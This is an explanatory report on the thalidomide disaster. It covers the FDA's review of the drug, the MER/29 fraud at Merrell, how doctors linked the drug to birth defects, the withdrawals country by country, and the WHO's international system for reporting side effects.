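The FDA questioned doctors and checked birth statistics to find cases of phocomelia, a condition in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. It linked ten cases to thalidomide from the American trials and at least seven more to drugs that families had obtained abroad. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US* attributes nine cases to the trials and eight to drugs from abroad, for a total of seventeen.

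No American review could have prevented cases caused by thalidomide obtained abroad. Sherri Chessen, a children's television presenter in Arizona, took Distaval that her husband had brought back from England. In July 1962, while she was pregnant, she learned that it was thalidomide. Her doctor arranged an abortion, but the hospital cancelled it after newspapers reported the case, and she went to Sweden for one. The fetus was severely deformed, according to Warsh. A count of births would not include her pregnancy.

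Kelsey never claimed the FDA had found every case. Doctors had handed out the samples casually and might never have seen the patients again. Some parents did not want to publicize what had happened to their child. Nobody knows how many stillbirths and miscarriages the drug caused, some of them perhaps before the woman knew she was pregnant. Still, Kelsey thought there were probably not many more cases in the United States.

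Survivors dispute the official figures, by which only six living Americans were injured by the thalidomide samples. *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*, in Scientific American, also says the figure is wrong. *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits* (Weingartner, 2026) reports that people whose mothers were given the drug without being told what it was now want the government to recognise them. Jennifer Vanderbes, who went through thousands of FDA documents for her 2023 book *Wonder Drug*, concluded that the samples had probably harmed scores of Americans.

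The official figure of seventeen is best read as a minimum. She found that another company, Smith, Kline & French, had tested thalidomide in the United States from 1956 to 1958, before Merrell took it up. The FDA's inspectors worked from Merrell's list of doctors, so they would have had no reason to visit doctors who had received the drug only from the earlier company. However, similar deformities also occur without thalidomide, and sixty years later it is hard to prove what caused any particular one.

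Even if there were a hundred American victims rather than seventeen, Canada, where pharmacies sold the drug, would still have had about ten times as many victims per person.

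## Whether the FDA's thalidomide decision came from system, skill or luck

Canada accepted thalidomide under a drug law much like the American one, probably on much the same evidence, so the law alone does not explain why the drug never reached American pharmacies. The way the FDA worked, the person who happened to read the file, or chance may also have mattered.

### The agency behind the reviewer

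Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, credits the agency in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of American drug regulation. He stresses that Kelsey belonged to a team that applied new professional standards to Merrell's application. Warsh adds that the popular story of one woman against a powerful company often leaves this out.

Kelsey took the same view. When President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962, she felt she was accepting it for many federal workers, and she called the review "a team effort". She also complained that the three reviewers hardly worked together, but this is consistent with her view because each could delay the application without the others' agreement.

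The agency had also changed before Kelsey arrived. Its staff had commonly lunched at fancy restaurants with company representatives, but that had stopped by 1960. Ralph Smith, who had run the new drug branch since 1950, was a pharmacologist, and he hired a physician with a doctorate in pharmacology. The question about pregnancy also owed a lot to Kelsey's surroundings. She could not say exactly where it came from, but several colleagues were already asking it about drugs in general. Kirk found that medical journals had discussed drug damage in pregnancy by the time thalidomide went on sale in West Germany, and that American researchers led the field.

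Still, the system relied on only about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, and several of them worked half-time. Many had just finished their hospital training and were building up a practice in town. The pay was low, and some left for drug companies.

Carpenter's larger argument is that the FDA became powerful by winning the regard of several audiences, including the public, Congress, scientists and the drug industry, according to a former FDA employee's review of the book in the magazine Asterisk. That reputation gives officials a strong reason not to approve a drug that then visibly injures people. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, Carpenter described Kelsey's refusal as "the most vivid event in building this reputation".

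This explains events after July 1962 much better than Kelsey's actions in November 1960, when hardly anyone had heard of her. Her fame was partly a political project. Senator Kefauver's subcommittee leaked her story to the Washington Post to help his stalled drug bill. His group also proposed her for the medal after the government had announced that year's winners. By December she was among the ten most admired women in the world in the Gallup Poll.

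Later reviewers therefore knew what could result from holding back a drug that should be held back. The incentive is lopsided, though, because patients who go without a good drug often never find out. That changed somewhat in the 1980s, when people with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to new medicines. Carpenter thinks their attacks on the agency's moral standing influenced it far more than earlier complaints about slow approvals had.

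### What Kelsey brought to the file

Few reviewers can have been better prepared than Kelsey. As a graduate student in 1937, she helped test the poisonous medicine that led to the 1938 drug law, observing rats as their kidneys failed. She later studied how pregnant rabbits and their embryos processed quinine.

From 1950 to 1952 Frances Kelsey screened papers for the Journal of the American Medical Association. She and two colleagues kept an informal list of authors whose work was persistently poor. Rejecting their papers did little good, because other journals nearly always published them. Eight years later she recognised many of the names in the applications that companies sent to the FDA. She doesn't say that any of them had tested thalidomide for Merrell, so the list may not have helped directly with that application. But after two years of reading bad papers, she was unlikely to accept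 thirty testimonials as evidence.

Other people at the FDA kept similar lists and compared notes. After the 1962 reform, companies had to name everyone who was testing their drugs, and the agency put the names on punched cards so that staff could match doctors with drugs. Kelsey later ran the unit that checked these doctors' work. Between 1964 and the end of 1990, the FDA declared 71 of them ineligible to test new drugs.

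Her firmness under pressure is harder to turn into a procedure. Smith's support helped when Merrell complained, but she signed the letters. Merrell also offered her several compromises, such as a warning on the label, and a reasonable reviewer might have accepted one.

### How much depended on chance

Kelsey got the thalidomide file only because she was new and it looked easy. If it had gone to someone else, the chemist and the pharmacologist would still have found gaps in it, so a different medical officer would probably not have approved the drug in the first few months. The choice of officer would have mattered later, once Merrell had fixed the simpler problems.

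Finding Florence's letter about nerve damage was less accidental than it sounds, because the FDA's reviewers regularly looked through the British Medical Journal, where it appeared. The FDA had also objected in November 1960, about seven weeks before the letter was published, to the lack of evidence on long-term use. The review deserves credit for catching the nerve damage, since the reviewers had asked for the kind of study that would have revealed it, but much less credit for birth defects, because they asked about pregnancy late and as one question among several.

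It was also lucky that Merrell's application was so poor, since a better one would have been harder to refuse.

The timing of the discovery in Europe mattered most. At the conference in September 1961, someone suggested releasing thalidomide with a label stating that its safety in pregnancy was unknown. The FDA had accepted such statements for other drugs, and Merrell was also willing to print a warning about nerve damage. Merrell had not yet satisfied the reviewers, but an agreement within the following year looks quite possible. The label would have protected some women, though not those who took the drug before they knew they were pregnant.

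### The sceptical account

An article in the winter 2024–25 issue of *Regulation*, the magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a much less flattering account of the FDA's decision. It points out that the FDA never rejected thalidomide and was only waiting for more information from Merrell, and it argues that the agency would eventually have approved the drug. It cites two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argue that even the stricter 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. The rodent strain that could have revealed the birth defects was not in common use, and an application of ordinary size might have included too few affected newborns to raise suspicion.

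The critics are right that the FDA had not made a final decision. But under the 1938 law, reviewers normally kept a drug off the market by telling the company that its application was incomplete, so "only waiting" understates what the FDA did. It is also plausible that the FDA would eventually have approved thalidomide, for the reasons above. The argument about rodents is less convincing, because the FDA had also asked for evidence from pregnant women.

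The article also reports an anecdote from Solomon Steiner, whom it presents as a colleague of Kelsey's at the drug company Lederle. According to Steiner, Kelsey was reluctant to take a stand on any drug, and she kept asking for more information partly to hide that she had mislaid some of Merrell's papers.

Steiner's story does not fit Kelsey's record well. It has her working at Lederle after her long career at the FDA, but she was still at the agency in the early 1990s, in her late seventies. Kelsey describes an earlier connection, a teaching fellowship in South Dakota that Lederle paid for from 1954 to 1957, before she joined the FDA. She also did not avoid decisions. Along with thalidomide she received an application for an enema, which went on sale, so she assumed that she must have approved it.

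Kelsey may still have lost some papers, and she would have had little reason to mention it. But lost papers cannot account for the delay, because the other two reviewers had objections of their own and Merrell had never done studies of early pregnancy.

The critics' strongest point is that a regulator whose only aim is to keep out dangerous drugs can simply stall while patients in other countries act as "coal mine canaries". With thalidomide, stalling would have looked as good as careful review, but it would also have kept good drugs from patients. The critics cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that approvals of new drugs after 1962 were 61 percent below the number he had projected. His figure measures the effect of the 1962 law and is weak evidence about the older safety rule that Kelsey applied, but it is a good reason not to treat every delay as a success.

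### The Merrell drug that the FDA approved

In April 1960, four months before Kelsey arrived, the FDA cleared another Merrell drug, MER/29 (triparanol). It lowered cholesterol, and most doctors then believed that high cholesterol led to clogged arteries. It also caused cataracts, and several hundred patients sued. A California appeals court set out the evidence in *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc* (Salsman, 1967), and a federal appeals court did so in *Sidney Roginsky, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Richardson-merrell, Inc., Defendant-appellant* (Friendly, 1967).

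The FDA's review of MER/29 began much as its thalidomide review did. When Merrell applied in July 1959, only 116 people had taken the drug, none for more than six months, although cholesterol rose again whenever a patient stopped taking it. The FDA called the application incomplete and the margin of safety low, and asked for a two-year study in rats and a three-month study in dogs. Merrell's Joseph Murray, who later handled thalidomide, replied that the company's tests in rats and monkeys had found no changes in the blood, and that a 16-month study had adequately shown the drug to be safe in monkeys.

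The statement about blood was false, and Salsman lists many other false claims. In one study all the rats had died, but the application reported four deaths out of eight. Merrell's staff made up weights and blood tests for dead rats as if they were alive and taking the drug. A senior scientist ordered a laboratory technician, Beulah Jordan, to change the monkeys' weights and add a monkey that had never existed. She protested, and her supervisor told her to do it and be quiet.

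Nobody could have learned from the file that one of the monkeys was made up, but reviewers could have seen that the rat study was missing. A two-year study that began after the FDA's request could not have ended before the summer of 1961, yet the agency cleared the drug about nine months after Merrell applied. The reviewers must have dropped the request or accepted less evidence.

What the FDA's reviewers knew about eye damage is less clear. According to Friendly, Merrell told the FDA that eight of twenty rats on the drug had developed cloudy corneas, and Murray added a consultant's opinion that this was common in laboratory rats. Salsman found that the company had reported only mild inflammation. It had also withheld a later result, in which 25 of 36 rats developed cloudy eyes, and had left out a dog that went blind. If Salsman is right, the reviewers had very little evidence of eye damage,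 but if Friendly is right, they had a clue and accepted a harmless explanation for it, much as Murray later hoped Kelsey would accept vitamin deficiency as an explanation.

Merrell's drug MER/29 went on sale in June 1960. In January 1961 Merck, a rival company, told Merrell that the drug had caused cataracts in Merck's test animals. Merrell did not report this, and the rules did not require it to, because they covered only results from a company's own laboratories and from investigators it had supplied. That March, after 300,000 people had used the drug, a vice president proposed adding a warning about thinning hair. He admitted that the company had not changed its literature earlier because it was afraid to "stir the pot" in Washington.

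Merrell told the FDA about cataracts in October 1961, after its own dogs had developed them and the Mayo Clinic had found them in two patients. John Nestor of the FDA replied that the agency had enough evidence to suspend approval, but the drug stayed on sale for another 180 days, with a stronger warning to doctors from December. Merrell withdrew it on 17 April 1962, when almost half a million patients were taking it, according to Time's *Medicine*. A later FDA history of cholesterol drugs says the withdrawal followed the agency's discovery of the false data, while in Friendly's account the mounting reports of cataracts were reason enough. The review itself had not exposed the fraud.

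The FDA's approval of MER/29 is a serious problem for the explanation that credits the system. Both drugs came from Merrell, were reviewed under the same law and got the same first response from the FDA. But the thalidomide file had visible gaps, while the MER/29 file had invented results. The medical reviewer may also have differed, because Kelsey arrived only after MER/29 was approved. One pair of drugs cannot show which difference mattered more. The MER/29 scandal cannot explain Kelsey's caution, because the FDA learned of the cataracts only six weeks before the news about thalidomide.

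The case also counts against the argument, made by FDA critics at the Cato Institute, that companies have strong incentives to avoid selling dangerous drugs. Merrell had those incentives, and its staff still falsified the data. Friendly's court threw out an award of punitive damages because it saw too little evidence that top managers had known. That suggests the incentives can fail because the executives who would answer for a disaster may not be the people who write up the animal tests.

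### What a regulator can build in

Kirk concluded that stricter law, a central authority and the reviewer's particular care together spared the United States, according to Christoph Friedrich's foreword. That fits the evidence better than any single explanation. Even the most careful British official could not have refused thalidomide, because there was no application to refuse. The FDA had the powers it needed to refuse MER/29 but approved it.

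The most useful part of the system is the requirement that the sponsor prove the drug safe, which any country can write into law. Kelsey could not have shown that thalidomide was dangerous, and she did not have to. A law can also make it easy for reviewers to hold a file before the drug is on sale. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market by sending a letter every sixty days, while MER/29 stayed in pharmacies for months after an FDA official had said there was enough evidence to suspend it. Other agencies can also copy the rule that gives each discipline its own veto.

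Some individual skills can also become routine, as the lists of unreliable doctors did. The FDA also began inspecting animal laboratories and comparing their records with what sponsors had submitted, which is the obvious way to catch data on monkeys that never existed. Kelsey said the inspectors found fudging everywhere they looked.

A regulator cannot count on having a reviewer who keeps asking questions after she receives a plausible answer, though it can protect her when a company complains. It also cannot count on a sponsor being careless enough to leave obvious gaps in its application. Holding up an application only delays the decision. The delay protected Americans from birth defects because doctors elsewhere found that thalidomide caused them before Merrell had completed its application.

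## How doctors traced the birth defects and how countries withdrew the drug

Doctors found the cause of the birth defects mainly by asking mothers which medicines they had taken. Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney each made the connection to thalidomide in 1961. The first known victim, a girl without ears, had been born in Germany five years earlier. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had given his wife free samples of the drug, according to the geneticist Debra Kennedy in *Thalidomide* (2016).

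### Why it took five years

Lenz told reporters in August 1962 that deformities of this kind had affected about one baby in 50,000 before thalidomide, according to *Every 200th German Baby*, a wire story in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie* (Lenz and Knapp, 1962) reported that by 1961 the rate among newborns in Hamburg was 0.17 percent, or about one in 600, while other malformations had not become more common.

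That is an increase of more than eightyfold, but it was hard to see from inside one hospital. A maternity ward with 1,000 births a year would have had one or two such babies, and its doctors could easily have thought the cases were isolated. Nobody was adding up cases from many hospitals, so the authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia had to count them afterwards. According to Time's *Sleeping Pill Nightmare*, a team from four universities set out to check every malformed birth in the state since January 1959.

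The mothers also seemed well, because thalidomide harmed embryos at doses that at most made the woman drowsy. Kelsey recalled that this confused even the specialists in birth defects. The damage came to light seven or eight months after the woman took the tablets, and by then she might have forgotten them. Some women never knew they had taken thalidomide, because manufacturers also mixed it into remedies for headaches, coughs, asthma and flu. *Thalidomide and phocomelia*, a paper from 1962, counted more than a dozen preparations in at least 16 countries.

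Doctors had plenty of other suspects, including heredity, pollution and fallout from nuclear tests, according to Van Robays (2016), in *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*.

Smith, Kline & French, which tested thalidomide in the United States before Merrell did, turned it down partly because two women in its tests had deformed babies, according to a book that The Conversation summarises. The book also says that a Grünenthal doctor heard of further cases in 1959. If both accounts are right, drug companies had some of the evidence in their files two years before Lenz began asking questions.

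### Lenz and Grünenthal

For several months in 1961 Lenz, a paediatrician at Hamburg's university clinic, visited affected families with Karl Schulte-Hillen, the father of one of the children. Contergan, Grünenthal's brand of thalidomide, had come up before, but many of the parents had not mentioned it. On 11 November a mother told Lenz that she had taken it. The next day a father said he thought Contergan was the cause, because he had read that it could damage nerves, Scientific American reports. This was one of Lenz's best leads, and the same side effect had helped to hold up Merrell's application in Washington.

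Lenz asked whether Schulte-Hillen's wife, Linde, had taken the drug. At first she could not remember taking it, but then she recalled that the whole family had taken a sedative on the day of her father's funeral, when she was a month pregnant. She had swallowed one or two tablets.

On 15 November Lenz telephoned Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's chief scientist, who earned a share of the price of every package, and told him to take Contergan off the market. Lenz repeated the demand in a letter the next day, arguing that the company should not sell the drug until someone had shown it was safe. No West German law required this of Grünenthal, though American law already required it of Merrell.

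Lenz went public on 18 November at a conference of paediatricians in Düsseldorf. He said he suspected a particular substance, which he did not name, but could not yet prove it. He warned that each month of delay would mean dozens more damaged babies. Two days later, three company representatives came to Hamburg and demanded his material. They refused to promise not to use it to sue him.

At a meeting with state officials on 24 November, Grünenthal agreed only to a label warning against use in pregnancy. After its representatives left, the officials heard Lenz out and decided that a label was not enough, and that even a quiet withdrawal would leave tablets in people's homes. They arranged for the state's interior ministry to tell local health departments to stop sales. On Sunday 26 November the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* printed the story, and within hours Grünenthal announced that it was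 withdrawing the drug, 15 days after the first of Lenz's two decisive interviews.

### McBride in Sydney

McBride was an obstetrician at the Women's Hospital in Sydney. In June 1961 he persuaded the hospital to stop prescribing thalidomide to pregnant women, after he and a midwife, Pat Sparrow, had seen several deformed babies, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on*. *The Lancet* published his three-paragraph letter on 16 December 1961, three weeks after Grünenthal's withdrawal. The letter reported that about one in five women who had taken the drug in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child, according to *Thalidomide* by the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke (2003).

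It is unclear how much credit McBride deserves. Sparrow's part went largely unnoticed, and some accounts credit her with the discovery. The dates are also unclear. The BBC's *Thalidomide scandal* dates McBride's letter to *The Lancet* to June, six months before it appeared. Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Australia as well as Britain, did not warn the Australian government until December. McBride also damaged his own reputation by falsifying data in a later paper arguing that another pregnancy drug, Debendox, caused birth defects. None of this weakens the case against thalidomide, because Lenz and other German doctors established it without him.

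### What the numbers could prove

Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of children with missing or shortened limbs had taken thalidomide, according to the University of Pittsburgh. According to Sydney University Press, he presented this count in Düsseldorf, but he probably reached it later, since he had begun to focus on Contergan only a week before he spoke there.

A figure like 41 of 46 is alarming only if few other mothers took the drug. If nine out of ten pregnant women in Hamburg had been using Contergan, the figure would not have been evidence against it. Lenz had no comparison group, but sales gave a rough idea of how common the drug was. About five million people in West Germany, fewer than one in ten, had taken thalidomide.

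In 1962, the German paediatric researcher H. Weicker and his colleagues compared thalidomide exposure in 50 children with deformities and 90 without. They found exposure in 34 of the first group (68 percent) and 2 of the second (2 percent). The odds of exposure were about 94 times higher among the affected children (34 to 16, against 2 to 88). Mothers of babies with deformities search their memories harder than other mothers do, which inflates such a comparison, but this could hardly produce a gap this large.

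McBride worked in the opposite direction, from women who had taken the drug to their babies. His 1963 paper covered 41 babies whose mothers had received thalidomide from the hospital in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy. Fourteen of them, or 34 percent, had limb defects, compared with 0.24 percent of 21,485 other babies born in the same area of Sydney from 1957 to 1962. Unlike Lenz's and Weicker's figures, this method gives the risk to a woman who takes the drug. But the sample was small, and Kennedy puts the range of estimates for exposure in the critical period at 10 to 50 percent. Nobody knows how many women took thalidomide then and had healthy babies.

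One possible remaining objection was that women took thalidomide because they were ill, sleepless or nauseous, and that the underlying condition had hurt the babies. The best answer came from the exact dates on which women had taken the drug, because a condition such as insomnia would not explain why the type of defect changed with the date. Edelgard Nowack had 945 case records in 1965 but used only the 82 in which documents and statements gave a precise date, according to Newman (2014), in *English translations of 3 early German papers*. Counting from the first day of the mother's last period, children without ears had nearly all been exposed between days 34 and 38, those without arms between days 38 and 43, and those with shortened legs between days 40 and 47. Hardly any typical case involved exposure only before day 34 or after day 50.

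Nowack did not fully trust even hospital charts. One chart recorded tablets on only two days, while the mother remembered getting the same sleeping pill almost every night.

Cases also rose and fell with sales, after a delay of several months. Canadian pharmacies began selling thalidomide in April 1961, and the wave of Canadian cases did not begin before December. In West Germany, cases fell sharply after July and August 1962, eight to nine months after the drug's withdrawal.

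### The comparison that Weicker lost

Weicker had suspected thalidomide before the link was public, and he wrote to American medical centres to ask about similar deformities. This was a good test, because a country without the drug should have had almost no cases if the drug was to blame. But he mistakenly believed that American pharmacies were selling thalidomide, so the lack of cases outside Cincinnati seemed to clear the drug. The FDA later obtained copies of the Grünenthal letters that gave this impression. Kelsey, whose account is the source for this episode, doubted that the company could have been confused about where its drug was on sale.

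Made-up numbers can show the effect of that one false belief. Suppose Weicker thought it equally likely that thalidomide or something else, such as a virus, was causing the deformities, and that a virus would have had one chance in five of sparing the United States. If Americans could not buy thalidomide, the drug would almost certainly have caused no cases there, so the lack of American cases raises the probability that the drug was to blame from 50 to about 83 percent. If Americans were buying it everywhere and the drug was to blame, a lack of cases would be very unlikely, say one chance in fifty, so the same replies from America lower the probability to about 9 percent.

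The reply from Cincinnati should have raised the most suspicion, because Merrell was based there and one of its test doctors, the obstetrician Ray Nulsen, was giving thalidomide to his pregnant patients. A 1961 article under Nulsen's name called the drug safe in late pregnancy. He later admitted under oath that Merrell's director of clinical research had written it, and that he had passed on his own results by telephone, over lunch or perhaps while playing golf. One of his patients took a single tablet in about October 1961, and her daughter, Gwen Riechmann, was born with shortened arms and clubbed feet in May 1962. Gwen was born too late to be among the cases that Weicker heard about, but those cases may well have come from the same trials.

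No one can know whether Weicker would have raised the alarm earlier with correct information. Kennedy gives 1,515 cases in Germany in 1961, more than 120 a month, so each month gained would have spared roughly that many children.

A country that refuses a drug therefore helps doctors elsewhere recognise the drug's harms, even if it refused for unrelated reasons. This only helps if investigators know where the drug is on sale, and Weicker had to rely on the manufacturer for that information. Any country without the drug can serve the same purpose, whether or not it refused the drug. West Germany had thousands of deformed babies and East Germany practically none, though radioactive fallout and viruses could easily cross the border between them. A similar difference appeared between Canada and the United States once Canada began selling the drug.

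### Taussig brings the evidence to Washington

Helen Taussig, the Johns Hopkins heart specialist, heard about the epidemic in January 1962 from a German doctor who had trained with her. Many of the children had heart defects as well as damaged limbs, and he thought she should see them. Two heart associations and the National Institutes of Health supported her trip. In Germany she talked to parents, scientists and drug manufacturers, and she was struck that some of the affected children had parents who worked for the drug companies.

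Merrell had withdrawn its FDA application for thalidomide about a month before Taussig met Kelsey and John Nestor on 6 April, and Taussig had not known that American doctors were testing the drug. Some accounts, including Van Robays's, wrongly say she rushed home to stop the FDA from approving it.

Taussig's visit to Germany still made a difference. The FDA had already received a report from two of its own officials who had been in Germany, and an American scientific attaché had sent another to the National Institutes of Health. Neither report had led the FDA to look for the remaining American tablets, but it demanded Merrell's full list of doctors five days after seeing Taussig's evidence. On the same day, 11 April, Taussig described the outbreak to the American College of Physicians. She later testified to a House committee considering a stricter drug law.

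### When each country stopped selling it

| Country | End of sales or supply | Time after West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 26 November 1961 | |
| Britain | End of November 1961 | Days |
| Canada | March 1962, though some pharmacies sold it until mid-May | 3 to 5 months |
| United States (samples only) | Merrell reported its recall complete on 20 July 1962 | 8 months |
| Australia | The government banned imports in August 1962 | 8 months |
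| Japan | September 1962 | 10 months |

The British withdrawal date comes from Wellcome Collection, and an MP gave the same month in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1962). Other accounts date the withdrawal to early December. No British official had the power to order a withdrawal, so Distillers made the decision.

Canada did have a drug regulator, and its officials knew of the reports from Germany two days after Merrell learned of them on 29 November 1961. In December the company warned all 18,500 doctors in Canada not to give the drug to pregnant women, but pharmacies kept selling it until the government asked Merrell to withdraw it about three months later. The health minister, J. Waldo Monteith, said afterwards that the early reports had been "sketchy".

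He was partly right. In December 1961 the published evidence consisted of a few short notes, and the FDA was also waiting for better information. But the FDA believed that only a few dozen American doctors had the drug, whereas any Canadian pharmacy could dispense it. Suspending sales of a sleeping pill for a few months would have done patients little harm, since other sedatives were available.

The warning to doctors could not have the same effect. The danger begins about six days after a woman's next period is due, when many women do not yet know they are pregnant. Doctors also had no control over tablets already at home. The MP in the British debate described a woman who had kept some from an earlier prescription. She took them on three nights while pregnant, and her baby was born with severe deformities.

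C. A. Morrell, who ran Canada's Food and Drug Directorate, seems to have regretted the withdrawal. When a doctor protested, Morrell replied that the drug might return if the medical profession took a stand, and encouraged him to rally his colleagues.

Australia allowed thalidomide in without testing it, and after the import ban in August 1962 the government did not make sure that existing stocks went unsold, according to the Liberal Party of Australia's *National apology all Australians impacted thalidomide tragedy* (2023). The drug stayed on sale longer in Japan than in any other country in the table.

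### The harm done by waiting

An Australian Senate inquiry found in 2019 that faster government action would have spared about 20 percent of the country's thalidomide survivors, according to SBS's *Call for support for thalidomide survivors*. That is about 25 of the 124 known survivors reported by the BBC. The delay probably harmed more people than that, because about 40 percent of affected babies died early.

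That group excludes babies born between the warning of December 1961 and about July 1962. They had already been exposed when the warning arrived, so no government action could have helped them.

Canadian pharmacies sold thalidomide for about 11 months, and officials knew of the suspected link to birth defects for the last three. If prescriptions had been steady, about a quarter of the harm from pharmacy sales would have come from those three months. Canada has somewhat more than 100 known victims, so a rough estimate is that sales in those months harmed up to about 30 children. Merrell's letter to doctors must have prevented some cases, which would lower the estimate, but sales of a new drug usually grow, which would raise it.

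### How many victims there were

Most historians and doctors estimate that 10,000 or more children were affected worldwide, about half of them in West Germany. The German medical review *Thalidomid-Embryopathie 60 Jahre* (2022) gives the same figures and adds that about 2,400 affected adults were still living in Germany.

Early counts of victims were much too high in some places and much too low in others. The wire story from August 1962 said thalidomide had deformed one in every 200 babies born in Germany the year before. With about a million births in West Germany, that would mean 5,000 victims in 1961 alone, roughly as many as in the entire epidemic. In Australia, by contrast, Sydney University Press gives 46 known cases, far fewer than the 124 survivors now known. The usual figure for Canada is a little over 100, but the book described in The Conversation suggests more than 400, many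 of whom died as infants.

Wellcome Collection's worldwide estimate is much larger, at about 24,600 live births out of 147,000 affected pregnancies. The number of lost pregnancies can only be estimated, because many miscarriages happened before anyone suspected the drug.

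## International reporting of drug side effects after thalidomide

The doctors who traced thalidomide's harms had no common place to report their suspicions. In the years that followed, the World Health Organization (WHO) began collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects from many countries.

### From ten countries to nearly all of them

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, took up drug safety in 1962. The next year it called for "a systematic collection of information on serious adverse drug reactions", especially after a medicine went on sale, according to WHO's *Networks*. In 1967 it approved a pilot project, for which the United States provided money, offices and computers. President Lyndon Johnson wrote that the system would help prevent tragedies like thalidomide.

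Bankowski and Dunne's conference volume *Drug Surveillance* (1994) includes an account of the programme's beginnings by Jan Venulet, who ran it for its first seven and a half years. The pilot opened on 7 February 1968 in Alexandria, Virginia, with twelve staff positions. The ten participating countries were Australia, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden, Britain, the United States and West Germany. West Germany was therefore sharing reports of harm ten years before its licensing system began.

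The pilot received 24,719 reports in two years. After the Assembly approved the results in 1970, the centre moved to WHO's headquarters in Geneva, partly so it would no longer depend on one participating country. In 1978 it moved to Uppsala in Sweden, where the Swedish government paid its running costs. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre is now a self-funded foundation with about 200 staff.

The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring has over 180 member countries and regions. WHO's last exact figure, for November 2023, was 156 full members and 22 associates. Belize, an associate since 2020, became a full member in June 2026 after improving the link between its reporting system and the global database, VigiBase, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026). VigiBase held 42.4 million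 reports at the end of 2025, or 39.5 million without duplicates, according to Panajotovikj and Mestres's *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (2026).

### The path of a report

If a patient develops jaundice two weeks after starting a new antibiotic, a doctor who suspects the drug can fill in a form with the patient's age and sex, the reaction, the dates and every medicine the patient was taking. A pharmacist or the patient can usually do the same. They don't need to prove at this stage that the drug caused the jaundice, because the system collects suspicions.

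The form goes to the national centre. In most countries, medical staff there judge how likely it is that the drug caused the reaction, often with advice from a committee of specialists, and then send the report to Uppsala. For the European Union, the EMA has instead forwarded reports from the EU's own database since 2017, according to its page *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*.

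Software at the Uppsala centre checks each report for missing or faulty entries and matches drug names and reactions to standard terms. Companies sold thalidomide as Contergan, Distaval, Kevadon and Talimol, so without this matching, doctors in different countries could have reported the same drug under different names. By the end of 1991 the centre's dictionary contained about 24,500 trade names and 6,300 active substances.

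### How a computer flags a drug

The first methods were simple. Canada set up its national system in 1965 under Ed Napke, who filed reports in pigeonholes and attached coloured tabs to the severe or unusual ones. When tabs clustered, his team looked more closely (Moore, 2004, *From coloured tabs to computerized signals*). Early on, the WHO centre's computer printed a list of every combination of drug and reaction not already in its records.

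In 1998 the Uppsala centre introduced a statistical method that gave earlier alerts than previous methods, according to WHO's *The Importance of Pharmacovigilance* (2002). The method's measure, the information component (IC), compares the number of reports that name both a drug and a reaction with the number expected by chance.

Take a database of 1,000,000 reports, of which 2,000 name the drug and 500 name the reaction. If the two were unrelated, the drug would appear in 0.2 percent of the 500 reaction reports, just as it does in the whole database. That makes 1 expected report. Suppose the database contains 8:

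IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(8.5 / 1.5) ≈ 2.5

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. An IC of 2.5 therefore corresponds to about 5.7 times the expected number, which is lower than the raw ratio of 8 because of the added halves. These hardly matter when counts are large, but they pull the IC toward 0 when counts are small. If 0.01 reports are expected and one arrives, the raw ratio is 100 but the IC is only about 1.6.

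Analysts also calculate a 95 percent range for the IC. If the lower end of that range is above 0, chance is an unlikely explanation. The lower end is about 1.3 for the combination with 8 reports, which therefore stands out, and about −2.2 for the one with a single report, which does not.

This gives someone a reason to read the eight reports, but it doesn't measure the risk to a patient, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug without side effects. It also doesn't establish a cause. Reports on a diabetes drug will often mention high blood sugar because the patients have diabetes, and a newspaper story about a side effect can prompt many more reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres applied a similar ratio to VigiBase and found 1.2 million combinations above their threshold, about 16 percent of those reported. Most of these can't be new discoveries, so Uppsala relies on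 a panel of clinical experts to decide which ones matter.

A low IC doesn't show that a drug is safe either, because the expected number depends on everything else in the database. Suppose a vaccination campaign adds 160,000 reports to the million, and 1,500 of them mention the same reaction. The expected number for the first drug rises from 1 to about 3.4, its IC falls to 1.1, and the lower end of the range drops just below 0. The drug is no longer flagged, though it is as dangerous as before. The campaign's share of reports is realistic, since reports involving COVID-19 vaccines make up 13.9 percent of VigiBase. Analysts often leave those reports out because they can hide signals in this way.

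### A harm that pooled reports flagged early

Pooling helps most when a reaction is rare. Suppose the million reports were divided evenly among ten countries, and eight of those countries each had one report of the drug with the reaction. The expected number in each country would be 0.1. For a country with one report, the lower end of the range is about −2.5, so no national centre would flag the drug, but the pooled database clearly would. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin*, a 2026 study of bleeding in patients who take a cancer drug with a blood thinner, used VigiBase because few patients take both and any one country would have had too few informative reports.

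The best documented early case is clindamycin, an antibiotic that can cause colitis, a severe inflammation of the bowel. The WHO centre recognised the signal on 30 March 1973. American doctors received a warning letter in August 1974, more than 16 months later, and British regulators issued a warning in 1976. Venulet lists it with several others:

| Drug and suspected harm | Signal at the WHO centre | What followed |
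|---|---|---|
| Heparin (blood thinner): fainting, dizziness | 30 September 1972 | The manufacturer returned to an earlier preservative, January 1973 |
| Tilidine (painkiller): dependence | 31 December 1972 | Journal article in 1974; Finland refused to allow the drug on sale |
| Clindamycin (antibiotic): colitis | 30 March 1973 | Letter to American doctors, August 1974; British warning, 1976 |
| Erythromycin estolate (antibiotic): jaundice | 30 March 1973 | Warnings in Britain and Australia and withdrawal in Sweden, with national follow-up from November 1973 |

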